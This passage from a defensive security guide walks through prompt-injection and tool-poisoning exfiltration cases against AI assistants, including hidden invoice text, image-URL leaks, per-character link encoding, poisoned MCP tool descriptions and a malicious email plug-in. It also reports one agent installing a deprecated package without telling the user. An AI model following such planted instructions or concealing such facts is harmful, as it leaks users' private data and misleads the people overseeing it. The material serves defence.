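An isolated parser extracts the text and passes it to the reader, whose reply must fit a fixed schema. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, sets up its reader this way and gives it no tools and no memory of the plan. For the invoice, the schema allows only two whole numbers and an amount of money. The hidden instruction may well mislead the reader, but the reader has no tool for changing bank details, and the schema has no field for an account number or a sentence.

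The reader returns supplier number 2081, invoice number 7734 and $4,900, but not the thief's account number. The interpreter labels the three returned values as coming from the invoice. Ordinary code checks that supplier 2081 exists and that nobody has already paid invoice 7734, then looks up the supplier's account in the ledger. The payment policy requires an account number from the ledger and an amount of no more than $5,000, so the payment passes.

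The supplier still receives $700 too much, even though every part of the system worked as designed. The attacker chose the amount by writing it on the invoice. The attacker could also print $4,200 on the page and use hidden text to make the reader return $4,900, so that a clerk who opened the PDF would see the correct price. The schema checks that the amount is a sum of money, and the label correctly identifies the invoice as its source, but neither shows whether the company owes that amount.

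| Value | Source | What the invoice's author can still do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | Invoice | Name another supplier in the ledger | Compare it with the supplier on the order |
| Invoice number | Invoice | Invent a new number to get paid twice | Allow one payment per order |
| Amount | Invoice | Choose any sum up to the limit | Compare it with the price in the order |
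| Account number | Ledger | Choose among existing accounts by changing the supplier number | Keep the assistant from editing bank details |

The larger amount would benefit a dishonest supplier, or a thief who had already got a false account number into the ledger. A thief with no account in the ledger would gain nothing, because the money goes to the real supplier.

A stricter policy could also require the amount to come from a trusted source. The payment operation that takes only an order number already meets this requirement for orders with an agreed price.

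Electricity, repairs and hourly work have no agreed total, so the amount has to come from the supplier. If the assistant could never use an amount from an invoice, a clerk would have to handle all of these bills. The company could let the assistant pay any bill within 10% of the supplier's average for the past year and send the rest to a clerk. A supplier whose bills average $4,000 a month could then add as much as $400 to a typical bill without a person looking at it.

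## Limiting the ways data can leave

An outbound channel is any action of the system whose effect an outsider can observe, since data can leave through it. Sending an email is the obvious example, but an action can be an outbound channel even if everyone in the company thinks of it as reading.

An assistant with read-only access can still leak data. Suppose the company builds a version of the accounts assistant that can only search the ledger, fetch web pages and answer a clerk. To fetch a page, the software sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and most servers log the addresses they receive. Almost any text can follow the server's name in an address. A thief could send an invoice containing text that gets the assistant to request a page from the thief's server, with a supplier's account number added to the address. The thief could then read the number in the server's log,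 even though the assistant had changed no record and sent no message.

Displaying an image can also send data out. If the assistant's answer includes an image stored on another server, the clerk's browser requests it as soon as the answer appears, and the image's address can contain data.

A system can also leak data by writing it where an outsider can read it. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the agent copied restricted text into a ticket that the attacker could read. According to the security firm Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, data could leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to. That is a sensible starting assumption for a review, though a log that only the company's administrators can read leaks nothing by itself.

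### Images that load automatically

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's email, files and other Microsoft data. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could extract data by sending the user one email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, the instructions made it put private data into a web address. Willison (2025) had already seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products.

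*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded both Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and the software that removes links from Copilot's answers. The last barrier was a Content Security Policy, a website's list of the addresses from which the browser may load images and other material for a page. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted only Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker.

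Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in real attacks.

The simplest way to close this channel is to stop loading remote content automatically. The application can display only images that came with the message and show placeholders for the rest. The clerks who use the accounts assistant can manage without suppliers' logos. But a clerk may still click a link with data in its address, and showing the full address doesn't help much if the data is encoded. Blocking images in the clerk's browser also doesn't stop requests that the assistant makes from its vendor's servers.

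### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode reads the web and, with permission, the user's connected accounts to write reports. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 demonstration in which one email got the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a link containing them. The request came from OpenAI's cloud, so the customer's own web filters and browser settings could not detect it. OpenAI already restricted the web addresses from which ChatGPT could display images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the browsing tool.

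The model refused direct requests, and it flagged the researchers' web address as suspicious and searched for information about it instead of opening it. The version of the attack that finally worked every time had the agent encode the name and address first, so the software checking the request received only a meaningless string. A filter that scans outgoing requests for names or account numbers is a weak limit because a model can rewrite data in many ways.

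OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, after the fix ChatGPT would open only the exact links it received, without adding anything to them.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the same company got around the fix. The attacker's email supplied 37 complete links, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent opened them in the order that spelled out the private data. It never altered a link, so it obeyed the new rule. Because requests can arrive out of order, the researchers also made versions with a separate link for each character in each position, which takes 360 links for a block of ten letters or digits.

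Radware reported this attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to the Particle.news summary *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the fix stops the agent from opening links found in emails unless they are already publicly listed. This makes the attack harder because a link an attacker has just created will not be on a public list.

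### How much a choice can reveal

ZombieAgent worked because choosing between fixed requests also conveys information. If a system can choose freely among N permitted requests, and an outsider can tell which one it made, each request carries up to

log₂ N bits

With 37 links, each request carries up to log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, and k requests carry up to k times as much.

An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, which is about 26.6 bits. The table shows how many choices an efficient code would need to leak it.

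| What the outsider can tell | N | Bits per choice | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the system opened one particular link | 2 | 1.0 | 27 |
| Which of 37 links it opened | 37 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Which of 2,000 links it opened | 2,000 | 11.0 | 3 |
| Which eight digits it added to an address | 100,000,000 | 26.6 | 1 |

ZombieAgent used a simpler code with one link per character, so it would need eight requests. These are upper limits, because an agent may make mistakes and an outsider may miss some of its requests. However, N has to count everything the outsider can distinguish, including the absence of a request and when a request arrives.

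A shorter list of permitted requests slows a leak without stopping it. Cutting the list from 2,000 links to 37 only doubles the number of requests the attacker needs. Limiting the number of requests usually helps more. If the agent may open only one of the 37 links per session, the attacker needs six sessions to get the account number, which gives the company more time to notice.

Suppose the accounts assistant can send any of 2,000 suppliers a standard acknowledgement but cannot add text to it. In theory, its choice of supplier can convey about 11 bits of information, but each supplier sees only its own mailbox, so a dishonest one learns at most whether a message arrived. If the assistant could write the message itself, a dishonest supplier could receive a whole page of the ledger.

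### Permitted addresses that outsiders can use

Salesforce's Agentforce adds AI agents that can read a company's customer records, including entries that potential customers submit through a web form. In a demonstration called ForcedLeak, researchers at the security company Noma put instructions in one of these entries. When an employee asked the agent about the entry, the agent looked up other potential customers' email addresses and put them in an image URL.

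Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped the browser from requesting that image, but it still allowed requests to a domain whose registration had lapsed. Willison explains that the researchers registered the domain and received the data in their server's logs. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as saying the theft "would have been impossible" without this gap.

Noma reported the ForcedLeak vulnerability on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce introduced new controls on 8 September (ThaiCERT, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*). According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce recovered the domain and now stops its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

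A fixed list of allowed destinations is a strong limit because hostile text can't add an entry to it. The company should maintain the list by recording who controls each domain and which task needs it, and by deleting entries that nobody can justify. The list should contain exact server names, because an entry that covers every subdomain will also cover any that a new owner of the domain creates.

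A domain can also be unsafe while it still belongs to the right company. In March, Oasis published a chain of three flaws in Claude.ai, Anthropic's web assistant, described in *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026). One flaw let a link open a new chat with a pre-filled prompt that was partly hidden from the user. When the user pressed Enter, the hidden part got Claude to search the user's earlier conversations for sensitive information and save it to a file.

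Claude's code runs in a sandbox that restricts network access but allows connections to Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude. Anyone can open an account there. The invisible prompt contained the attacker's own API key, so Claude uploaded the file to the attacker's account, which the sandbox allowed. The attack on Claude Cowork two months earlier also ended with an upload to the attacker's account.

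The third flaw was a redirect on claude.com that could send visitors to any address. Google Ads checks an advertisement's link by its server name, so an attacker could buy a search advertisement that displayed a claude.com address and led to the prepared prompt. A redirect can defeat an allowlist in the same way if the software checks only the first address, because a permitted server can then forward the data to one that is not on the list. The software has to check each new address or refuse redirects.

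Anthropic has fixed the invisible prompt flaw, but it was still working on the other two when Oasis last updated its page on 27 May 2026.

When a service has many customers, the company has to check which account a request uses as well as which address it goes to. It can send requests through a gateway that replaces any credential the model supplied with the company's own. An upload then goes to the company's account, even if hostile text gave the model an attacker's key. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so it needs careful protection. Cloud storage and code hosting have the same problem, since attackers can use the same domains as legitimate customers.

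### A shared calendar and a package server

In January 2026 the security company Miggo published an attack that used Google's assistant Gemini to leak calendar data without sending it to an outside address. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless answer. The Hacker News reports that the attacker could see the new event under many companies' calendar settings. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* also covers the attack. Google has since fixed the flaw.

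A network rule would not have helped, because the data stayed inside Google Calendar. The calendar plug-in could close the channel by making each new event private and inviting only the user. An assistant that arranges meetings with outsiders can't work that way, but its plug-in can restrict the description to standard wording. The choice of time would still carry a little information, up to 6.3 bits for the 80 half-hour slots in a 40-hour week.

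Network rules work best against code that an attacker gets the system to run. The operating system or a gateway enforces them, so manipulating the model doesn't weaken them. They can block every address except the few that the system needs, but data may still leave through any of those.

ChatGPT runs code in containers that have no direct internet access and aren't supposed to be able to contact other accounts' containers. The code sometimes needs software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them through an internal server running JFrog Artifactory, a program for storing packages. In September 2026 Check Point Research described how this server connected the containers. Any container could attach text to an item on the server, and any other could read it, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Containers could send longer data in pieces.

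IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* reports that the containers' credentials were too broad. They were supposed to let the containers fetch packages, but also let them change the text attached to items. The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT. In the demonstration, the victim's session then picked up a task from the package server, read email from the connected Gmail account and left the results on the server for the attacker. It also answered the victim's question as usual. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only sign was a label beside the answer, which the system logged after it had read the data.

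OpenAI has taken the server out of service, and the channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. Read-only credentials would have prevented the containers from leaving messages, but they might not have closed the channel completely. A server that caches recent downloads responds faster when it already has the package, so one container might be able to tell what another had fetched.

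Check Point Research had already found another hidden way for data to leave ChatGPT's code containers in March 2026. It let a single malicious prompt send a summary of the user's content to an outside server without warning. Administrators who write network rules should also account for domain name lookups. A program that can't open a connection may still be able to look up a domain's numerical address, and the request can carry data in the domain name to a server run by the domain's owner.

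### Who else can use the destination

In five of these seven attacks, the data went to a destination that the owner had allowed and assumed was under its control.

| Attack | Where the data went | Why the destination looked safe |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Microsoft service that contacted other servers | Microsoft ran it |
| ForcedLeak | A domain on Salesforce's trusted list | Nobody had noticed that it had lapsed |
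| Gemini calendar | A new event | It was in the user's own calendar |
| Claude.ai | Anthropic's API | Anthropic ran it |
| ChatGPT containers | A package server | It was internal |

ShadowLeak was simpler because the browsing tool could contact any server. OpenAI's first fix limited how the agent could change a link, but not who could own the server it pointed to, which made ZombieAgent possible.

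For each permitted destination, the company needs to know who else can read from it, write to it or open an account on it, and whether it can forward requests elsewhere. Knowing that a supplier owns the destination is not enough if the supplier has many other customers who may also be able to use it.

Researchers demonstrated all seven attacks, and the published accounts mention no thefts by criminals. Gulf News says Check Point's finding doesn't mean attackers are secretly reading every ChatGPT account. However, medianet reports that Check Point traces the compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to the same package server. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none took place, because a leak from the vendor's servers, like ShadowLeak, leaves nothing in the customer's network logs.

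### Blocking outbound actions during a session

The company can also avoid the lethal trifecta by applying a rule like Meta's one-way switch. Once the model's input contains both private data and untrusted text, the software blocks every outbound channel for the rest of the session.

The rule works only if the company's list of outbound channels is complete. A company that listed email and web requests but forgot calendar events would still have been vulnerable to the Gemini attack.

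The rule also has to cover every order of events. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used connectors such as Gmail, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A file that the user shared could plant an instruction in that memory telling ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker before each answer. One shared file was enough to leak data from every later conversation. This is another reason to treat saved notes as untrusted input in later sessions.

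Correctly blocking a request can still leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to read a protected file. If the reply is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", it reveals that the file exists, and hostile instructions can make the agent email that fact to an outsider. Labels that follow data don't catch this leak because the blocked call returned no data to label. An attacker who has the agent try many files can build a list of those the company protects.

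Chinaei's proposed software records each refusal and treats the agent's next call as possibly influenced by it. It blocked all three attacks he tried, including one of this type, while a simpler check of where data came from blocked none. Three scenarios are a very small test, and the method may also stop harmless calls that follow a refusal. Chinaei doesn't claim that it covers leaks through timing.

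An easier precaution is to make refusals uninformative. The accounts assistant's ledger plug-in can return "no matching record" both when a record doesn't exist and when the assistant isn't allowed to see it. The company can also end the session after a few refusals. If the assistant can still send a standard acknowledgement, a supplier can learn one bit of information from whether it arrives. A company that can't accept even that leak has to let a clerk decide when to send the acknowledgement.

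## When the plug-in itself is hostile

When a thief emails the accounts assistant, the hostile text comes from the thief, and the mail plug-in that delivers it works as its publisher promised. If the plug-in's code allows replies only to known suppliers, that limit still holds after the email arrives.

A plug-in is hostile if its publisher, its code or its description works against the company that installed it. Limits inside the plug-in then give no protection, because the attacker wrote the code that enforces them. The plug-in's code can also use its credential at any time without involving the model.

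A plug-in's description is a danger in itself because it enters the model's input when the plug-in connects, before anyone has called the plug-in. Some designs that resist hostile emails rely on the description being safe. CaMeL, for example, keeps invoices out of its planner's input but includes the tools' descriptions.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that an attacker can put instructions in the description a model uses to learn how a tool works, an attack it called tool poisoning. The researchers wrote a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description included instructions to first read a settings file and a private login key, then pass their contents to the tool along with the numbers. The agent in the coding tool Cursor followed these instructions.

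The user had to approve the call, but the approval box didn't show the key. The settings file was also valuable because such files often hold other plug-ins' credentials.

The instruction can also be written to take effect only under certain conditions. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned tool that has the model forward the whole conversation when the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". A reviewer who reads the tool's description carefully might notice this, but *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that attackers can write instructions in invisible characters or put them in the descriptions of individual parameters.

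### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how one plug-in can steer another. The attack went as follows:

1. A user connects an assistant to an honest WhatsApp plug-in, which can list chats and send messages.
2. The user also connects the attacker's plug-in, which offers a random fact of the day. Its description is harmless, and the user approves it.
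3. The second time the attacker's plug-in starts, it supplies a different description. This one tells the model to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's earlier messages.
4. The user asks the assistant to send somebody a message. The model calls the WhatsApp plug-in with the attacker's number and the chat history.
5. The approval box shows an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi". The history is off to the right, where the user sees it only by scrolling.

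This was harmful because the WhatsApp plug-in had permission to message any number. The model never needed to call the attacker's plug-in, which had no access to WhatsApp, so confining that plug-in to a sandbox would have made no difference. If the WhatsApp plug-in had accepted only numbers from the user's contacts, its code would have rejected the call.

Invariant Labs then removed the hostile plug-in and sent the instructions to the user as an ordinary WhatsApp message, so that an honest plug-in carried the hostile data. The attack still leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers found it somewhat harder and had to adapt the text first. They suspect that models give more weight to a tool's description than to its results.

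The demonstration is old and has no reported success rate, but instructions in tool descriptions also worked against an unprotected agent in the more recent ToolFence tests.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 somebody used its name to publish what The Hacker News (2025) reported as the first malicious MCP server found in actual use. Koi, the security company that discovered it, gives the main steps:

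1. A developer copied the code of Postmark's genuine MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had not published its server there.
2. The first 15 versions worked properly.
3. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code. It sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.
4. When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Installed copies continued to work, and to leak.

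The leak relied on the plug-in's own permission to send email for the company. The model called the plug-in to email one recipient, and the plug-in returned a success message. No hostile text reached the model, so using a model that resisted every injection would not have reduced the leak.

A recipient check in the host would also have missed the copy, because the plug-in added the second address after the host approved the call. A network rule that let the plug-in contact only Postmark would probably have failed too, since Postmark's service delivered the copies. The company could have caught the second address by checking finished messages at a mail gateway that the plug-in didn't control.

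Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads before removal at 1,643. Downloads include repeat installations, so the number of victims is unknown.

Koi also warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, though this one apparently was not legitimate for that long. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, which would mean that all 15 clean versions appeared within two days. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, listed the package as malicious on 26 September. A company that waited a month before installing any new package would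 have avoided this one.

### Name collisions

The postmark-mcp developer relied on people looking for a familiar name. npm lets an organisation reserve a prefix for its packages, but anyone can register the same name without the prefix if it is free. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package that took the unprefixed name of the official MCP server for the Postgres database. During installation, the malicious package ran a script that sent the computer's name to an outsider, so the harm began before any assistant had used the plug-in.

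Names can also collide inside a running assistant. Suppose the accounts assistant has two plug-ins that each offer an operation called "send_email". When the model calls it, the host may pass the supplier's message to the wrong plug-in. The NSA warns that MCP clients often can't specify a unique identifier for a tool, which lets an outside server's responses override those of a legitimate one. The host can avoid this by adding a prefix to every operation's name, chosen by the company because prefixes chosen by publishers could also collide.

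### How many plug-ins are hostile

OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the components came from npm, its Python counterpart PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to carry out a task.

Of the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. OX also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills, presumably meaning flagged skills. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss much of this.

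These figures don't show what share of all plug-ins is hostile. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number OX flagged or explain how OX chose the half a million components. OX sells security products, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Academic measurements give some idea of what share of plug-ins are hostile, but they count different things. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers that were reachable from the internet in July 2026 and reported tool poisoning in 47 (11%). Such a finding doesn't prove that the publisher meant harm. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites an analysis that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and a study by Li and Gao that identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries. Most of these vulnerabilities are presumably honest mistakes.

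In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills from major marketplaces, about one for every 52 skills. They published the study through Snyk, which also sells security products, but their rate is more useful than a percentage of an unknown number of flagged servers because the payloads were confirmed and the total is known.

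### Abandoned servers that agents install

A developer may never choose the plug-in, because a coding agent asked to "set up a GitHub MCP" has to decide which package to install. Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one that its owner no longer recommends. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that the agent had apparently supplied the name from its training data in 98% of these sessions. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

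The 98% figure shows who picked the package in sessions that went wrong, but it doesn't measure how often sessions go wrong, because Glow left out every session in which the agent chose a maintained server or none. Glow also sells security software, and one of the four remedies its researcher proposes is for security companies to block such installations.

Glow found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. Hostile text can make the agent use the permission the developer gave for browsing to start any other program on the computer. The maintainers archived the code in May 2025 and won't fix it. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaw. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a different flaw in Anthropic's old Slack server, which is also unmaintained. Hostile text can get an agent to post a link with private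 data in its address, and Slack then sends that data to the linked site when it automatically fetches the link.

The deprecated packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, but one machine may download a package many times, so this isn't the number of affected machines. Telling the agent to check first isn't enough. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user it was deprecated.

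### What each control would have caught

The table compares the two cases above with a plug-in that is hostile from its first version, which seems to be common. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82%, presumably of the flagged MCP servers, were malicious in the first version OX observed. Some of these may have had clean versions before OX started looking.

| Control | WhatsApp demonstration | postmark-mcp | Hostile from the first version |
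|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Only if the reviewer distrusts the publisher | Yes, if someone checks the name with Postmark | Depends on the review |
| Fixed version and package hash | No | Yes, if fixed before 1.0.16 | No |
| Renewed approval when the description changes | Yes, if the approver reads it | No | No |
| Separate process and credentials | No | No | Protects other plug-ins' credentials |
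| Separate model input | Yes | No | Keeps its text away from other plug-ins |

An approved list limits which plug-ins staff can install. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends one for businesses, along with limits on who can enable a plug-in. Each entry should give the plug-in's exact package name, source and publisher, and somebody should confirm these on the publisher's own website. A marketplace listing is a poor substitute for this check. When OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, nine accepted it without review. The list also has to apply to coding agents. A business can enforce this, for instance, by blocking their access to public package libraries and giving them an internal one.

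### Fixed versions and hashes

Fixing a plug-in's version stops it from updating itself. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Checking the hash therefore also reveals whether a publisher has replaced the contents of a version without changing its number.

Fixing only the plug-in's version leaves a gap, because most plug-ins use other packages, whose versions can still change. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found that an MCP server in its lab had run with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks, although the settings named one exact release. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) explains that the launcher did not use the project's list of hashes and fetched whatever packages were current when it rebuilt the environment. Twenty-three of the 69 packages changed, including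 one for cryptography. The MCP servers on the same workstation could reach 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, so a hostile update to any one package could have reached them too.

Corelight then installed five servers once, from complete lists of hashes, and turned off updates. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages never changed. But frozen software misses security fixes. One server already had 40 outdated packages when Corelight froze it. Lagermann checks his own servers for known vulnerabilities every night, which is more work than most companies will expect a plug-in to need.

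The software also has to reject any plug-in that doesn't match the hash. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported in September 2026 that four major coding agents requested the approved version of a plug-in but didn't verify that they had received it.

Even a perfectly enforced package hash can miss the WhatsApp attack. The hostile plug-in changed its own description the second time it started, so the same code could produce both descriptions. The host would need to hash the description it receives at each connection.

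### Approving a plug-in again

The host can store the approved description, parameters and permissions, and suspend the plug-in if any of them change. MCP clients generally haven't done this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, says that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. The NSA found that a connected server can often gain new capabilities without fresh approval.

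Honest publishers also reword their plug-ins' descriptions, so clerks who were warned of every change would soon dismiss the warnings without reading them. An administrator is better placed to decide whether to accept a change, and should see the old and new text side by side with invisible characters marked.

This control can't examine the code. The description of postmark-mcp didn't need to change in version 1.0.16, because the hidden copy didn't depend on the model.

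### Keeping plug-ins apart

Running each plug-in in a separate process, with its own narrow token, stops a hostile one from taking the others' credentials directly. But processes under the same user account aren't well isolated from each other. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* describes a WhatsApp MCP server that accepted commands from any program running as the same user, so such a program could send messages from the user's account and read the user's files. Each plug-in should therefore have its own container or operating system account, and should check who is calling it. The credentials also have to be stored where the agent can't read them. Otherwise the agent may fetch them if a poisoned tool description contains an instruction to do so, as the description of Invariant's adding tool did.

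None of this stops plug-ins from influencing each other through the model, which reads all their descriptions and results together. Under the rule that a model should have only the privileges shared by every party whose text it has read, each plug-in's publisher counts as a party. The publisher of a currency converter has no right to pay the company's suppliers, so if the rule were applied strictly, the accounts assistant would lose its power to pay them once the converter was connected.

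The company can avoid this by writing the description itself. An administrator reads what the operation does and describes it in two plain sentences, which the host gives the model instead of the publisher's description. This is practical for a few plug-ins with stable operations, but somebody has to rewrite the description when an operation changes.

The plug-in's results still come from the publisher. Ordinary code can check that the converter's result is a number, as with the exchange-rate feed. A plug-in that returns free text, such as a news search, needs a separate reader that passes on only a restricted answer, so the main model can't use what the news says. The NSA suggests a coarser division between tools for public data and tools for sensitive data.

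### Services on the publisher's machines

All the file-based controls work only if the company has the file. But many MCP servers run on the publisher's computers, and the company's software only exchanges messages with them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of the MCP servers in OX's study ran this way.

If the publisher of such a service puts its source code on GitHub, a reviewer can read every line but can't tell whether the publisher's computers run that code. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article by an OX researcher, points out that a remote server can run something entirely different from its public repository. Hashing the repository doesn't help, because the company never receives the running program and so can't compare the two.

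Testing the service from outside has a similar weakness, because the publisher can change the code the day after the test or treat one customer differently from the rest. The operator may also change. OX examined the 5,095 hostnames behind 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers and found six on expired domains that anybody could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from every assistant still set up to use the old service.

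The NSA advises running the MCP server locally for private data. The company can then keep the reviewed code and control its updates. If the company must use a remote service, it can limit what the service receives. A remote currency converter needs an amount and two currency codes, so the host should send it those three values and nothing about the supplier or the invoice. A remote service that sends email has to receive the emails, and the company can't check from outside whether the service keeps copies.

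## Keeping the limits in force across an organisation

Limits on an assistant tend to loosen as people use it. Someone widens a token's scope to get a failed task working, a colleague adds a plug-in, and the person who chose the payment limit changes jobs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with five other cyber security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example. A company grants a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on this one. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent acts under its own trusted identity.

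The example is invented, but ordinary office decisions would be enough to cause it. Preventing it requires routine administration of each connection, from the initial request until the connection is removed.

### A named owner and a register entry

Each connection needs one named person who is responsible for it. For the accounts assistant's upload folder, the accounts payable manager is a good choice because she knows which suppliers use it and will notice when they stop. The IT department can run the folder but can't judge whether the company still needs it. Naming a team works less well because each member can assume somebody else is checking.

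The owner fills in a register entry before an administrator issues any credential. For the upload folder, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who can write | Anyone with the upload link, including people a supplier forwards it to |
| Format | PDF, one invoice per file, 10 MB at most |
| Parser | Text extractor in a fresh container for each file, without network access or credentials |
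| Data reachable | Orders, invoices and payments of the supplier on the invoice, and no other supplier's |
| Actions allowed | Match the invoice to an order, draft a message, reply to the supplier, propose new bank details, pay an order once at its agreed price up to $5,000 |
| Outbound channels | Replies to the address on record, and payments, because the supplier sees whether and when they arrive |
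| Approval | A clerk, after a phone call, for new bank details; the owner for payments above $5,000 or without an agreed price |
| Owner | Maria Keane, accounts payable manager (deputy: Tom Adeyemi) |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if anyone adds a plug-in or changes a scope |
| How to cut it off | Close the upload link, then revoke the assistant's ledger token |

The person requesting a connection usually knows its purpose but not how much it can reach. An administrator should therefore fill in the data and outbound channels from the actual credential and network rules. If the request mentions only invoices but the token also gives access to payroll data, the entry has to include the payroll data.

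Someone also has to compare the register with what is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend doing this periodically for agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the register. The NSA advises companies to scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers, and to repeat the scans because servers may change ports. It also recommends recording each tool's version and patch history in the inventory, so that staff can quickly tell whether a newly published flaw affects them. A network scan can miss a plug-in that runs on its publisher's computers, so an administrator can also check the list of applications that hold tokens for the company's mail, files and ledger.

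### Reviewing a new connection alongside the old ones

Plug-ins that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, so the reviewer needs to check each new request against the whole register. Suppose a clerk asks for a Slack plug-in that posts a daily payment summary to the finance channel. The register shows that suppliers' text enters through the upload folder, and that the channel, which seems internal, includes the company's outside accountants. Hostile text in an invoice could therefore cause the system to send data outside the company through the new plug-in. The reviewer could approve a version that posts only amounts and order numbers in a fixed layout, and the owner would add Slack to the upload folder's entry even though the folder itself had not changed.

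Changes to an existing connection need the same review as a new one. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and operators to consider the security risks whenever they introduce or update a setting. The NSA describes how the purpose of a harmless connection can change. Developers might set up an MCP server for local weather without restrictions, then reuse it to process information about the people or equipment at that location. A reviewer would have asked more questions if the original request had mentioned this information.

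### Testing with harmless planted instructions

Before the connection goes live, a tester should plant instructions in it that would do no damage if the assistant followed them. For the upload folder, the tester can create a dummy supplier in a copy of the ledger, then upload a test invoice with instructions to change that supplier's bank details and email a marker phrase to a mailbox the company owns. Other test invoices can put the instructions in hidden text or a file name, or contain a false account number and no instructions.

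The tester should record separately whether the model followed the instruction and whether the limit held. If the model ignores the instruction, the ledger plug-in never receives the forbidden request, and the limit goes untested. So the tester should also send that request straight to the plug-in with the assistant's credential. The model's behaviour may vary between runs, but the plug-in should refuse the request every time. If it accepts the request even once, that is a fault to fix before launch.

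ETSI requires operators to test a system before they deploy it and recommends independent testers. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The accounts assistant's owner should also repeat the test with planted invoices after a change of model, since a new model may respond differently to the same text. The test should set off an alert, because if nobody in the company notices the marker phrase leaving, they are likely to miss a real account number too.

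### Logs that can explain a payment

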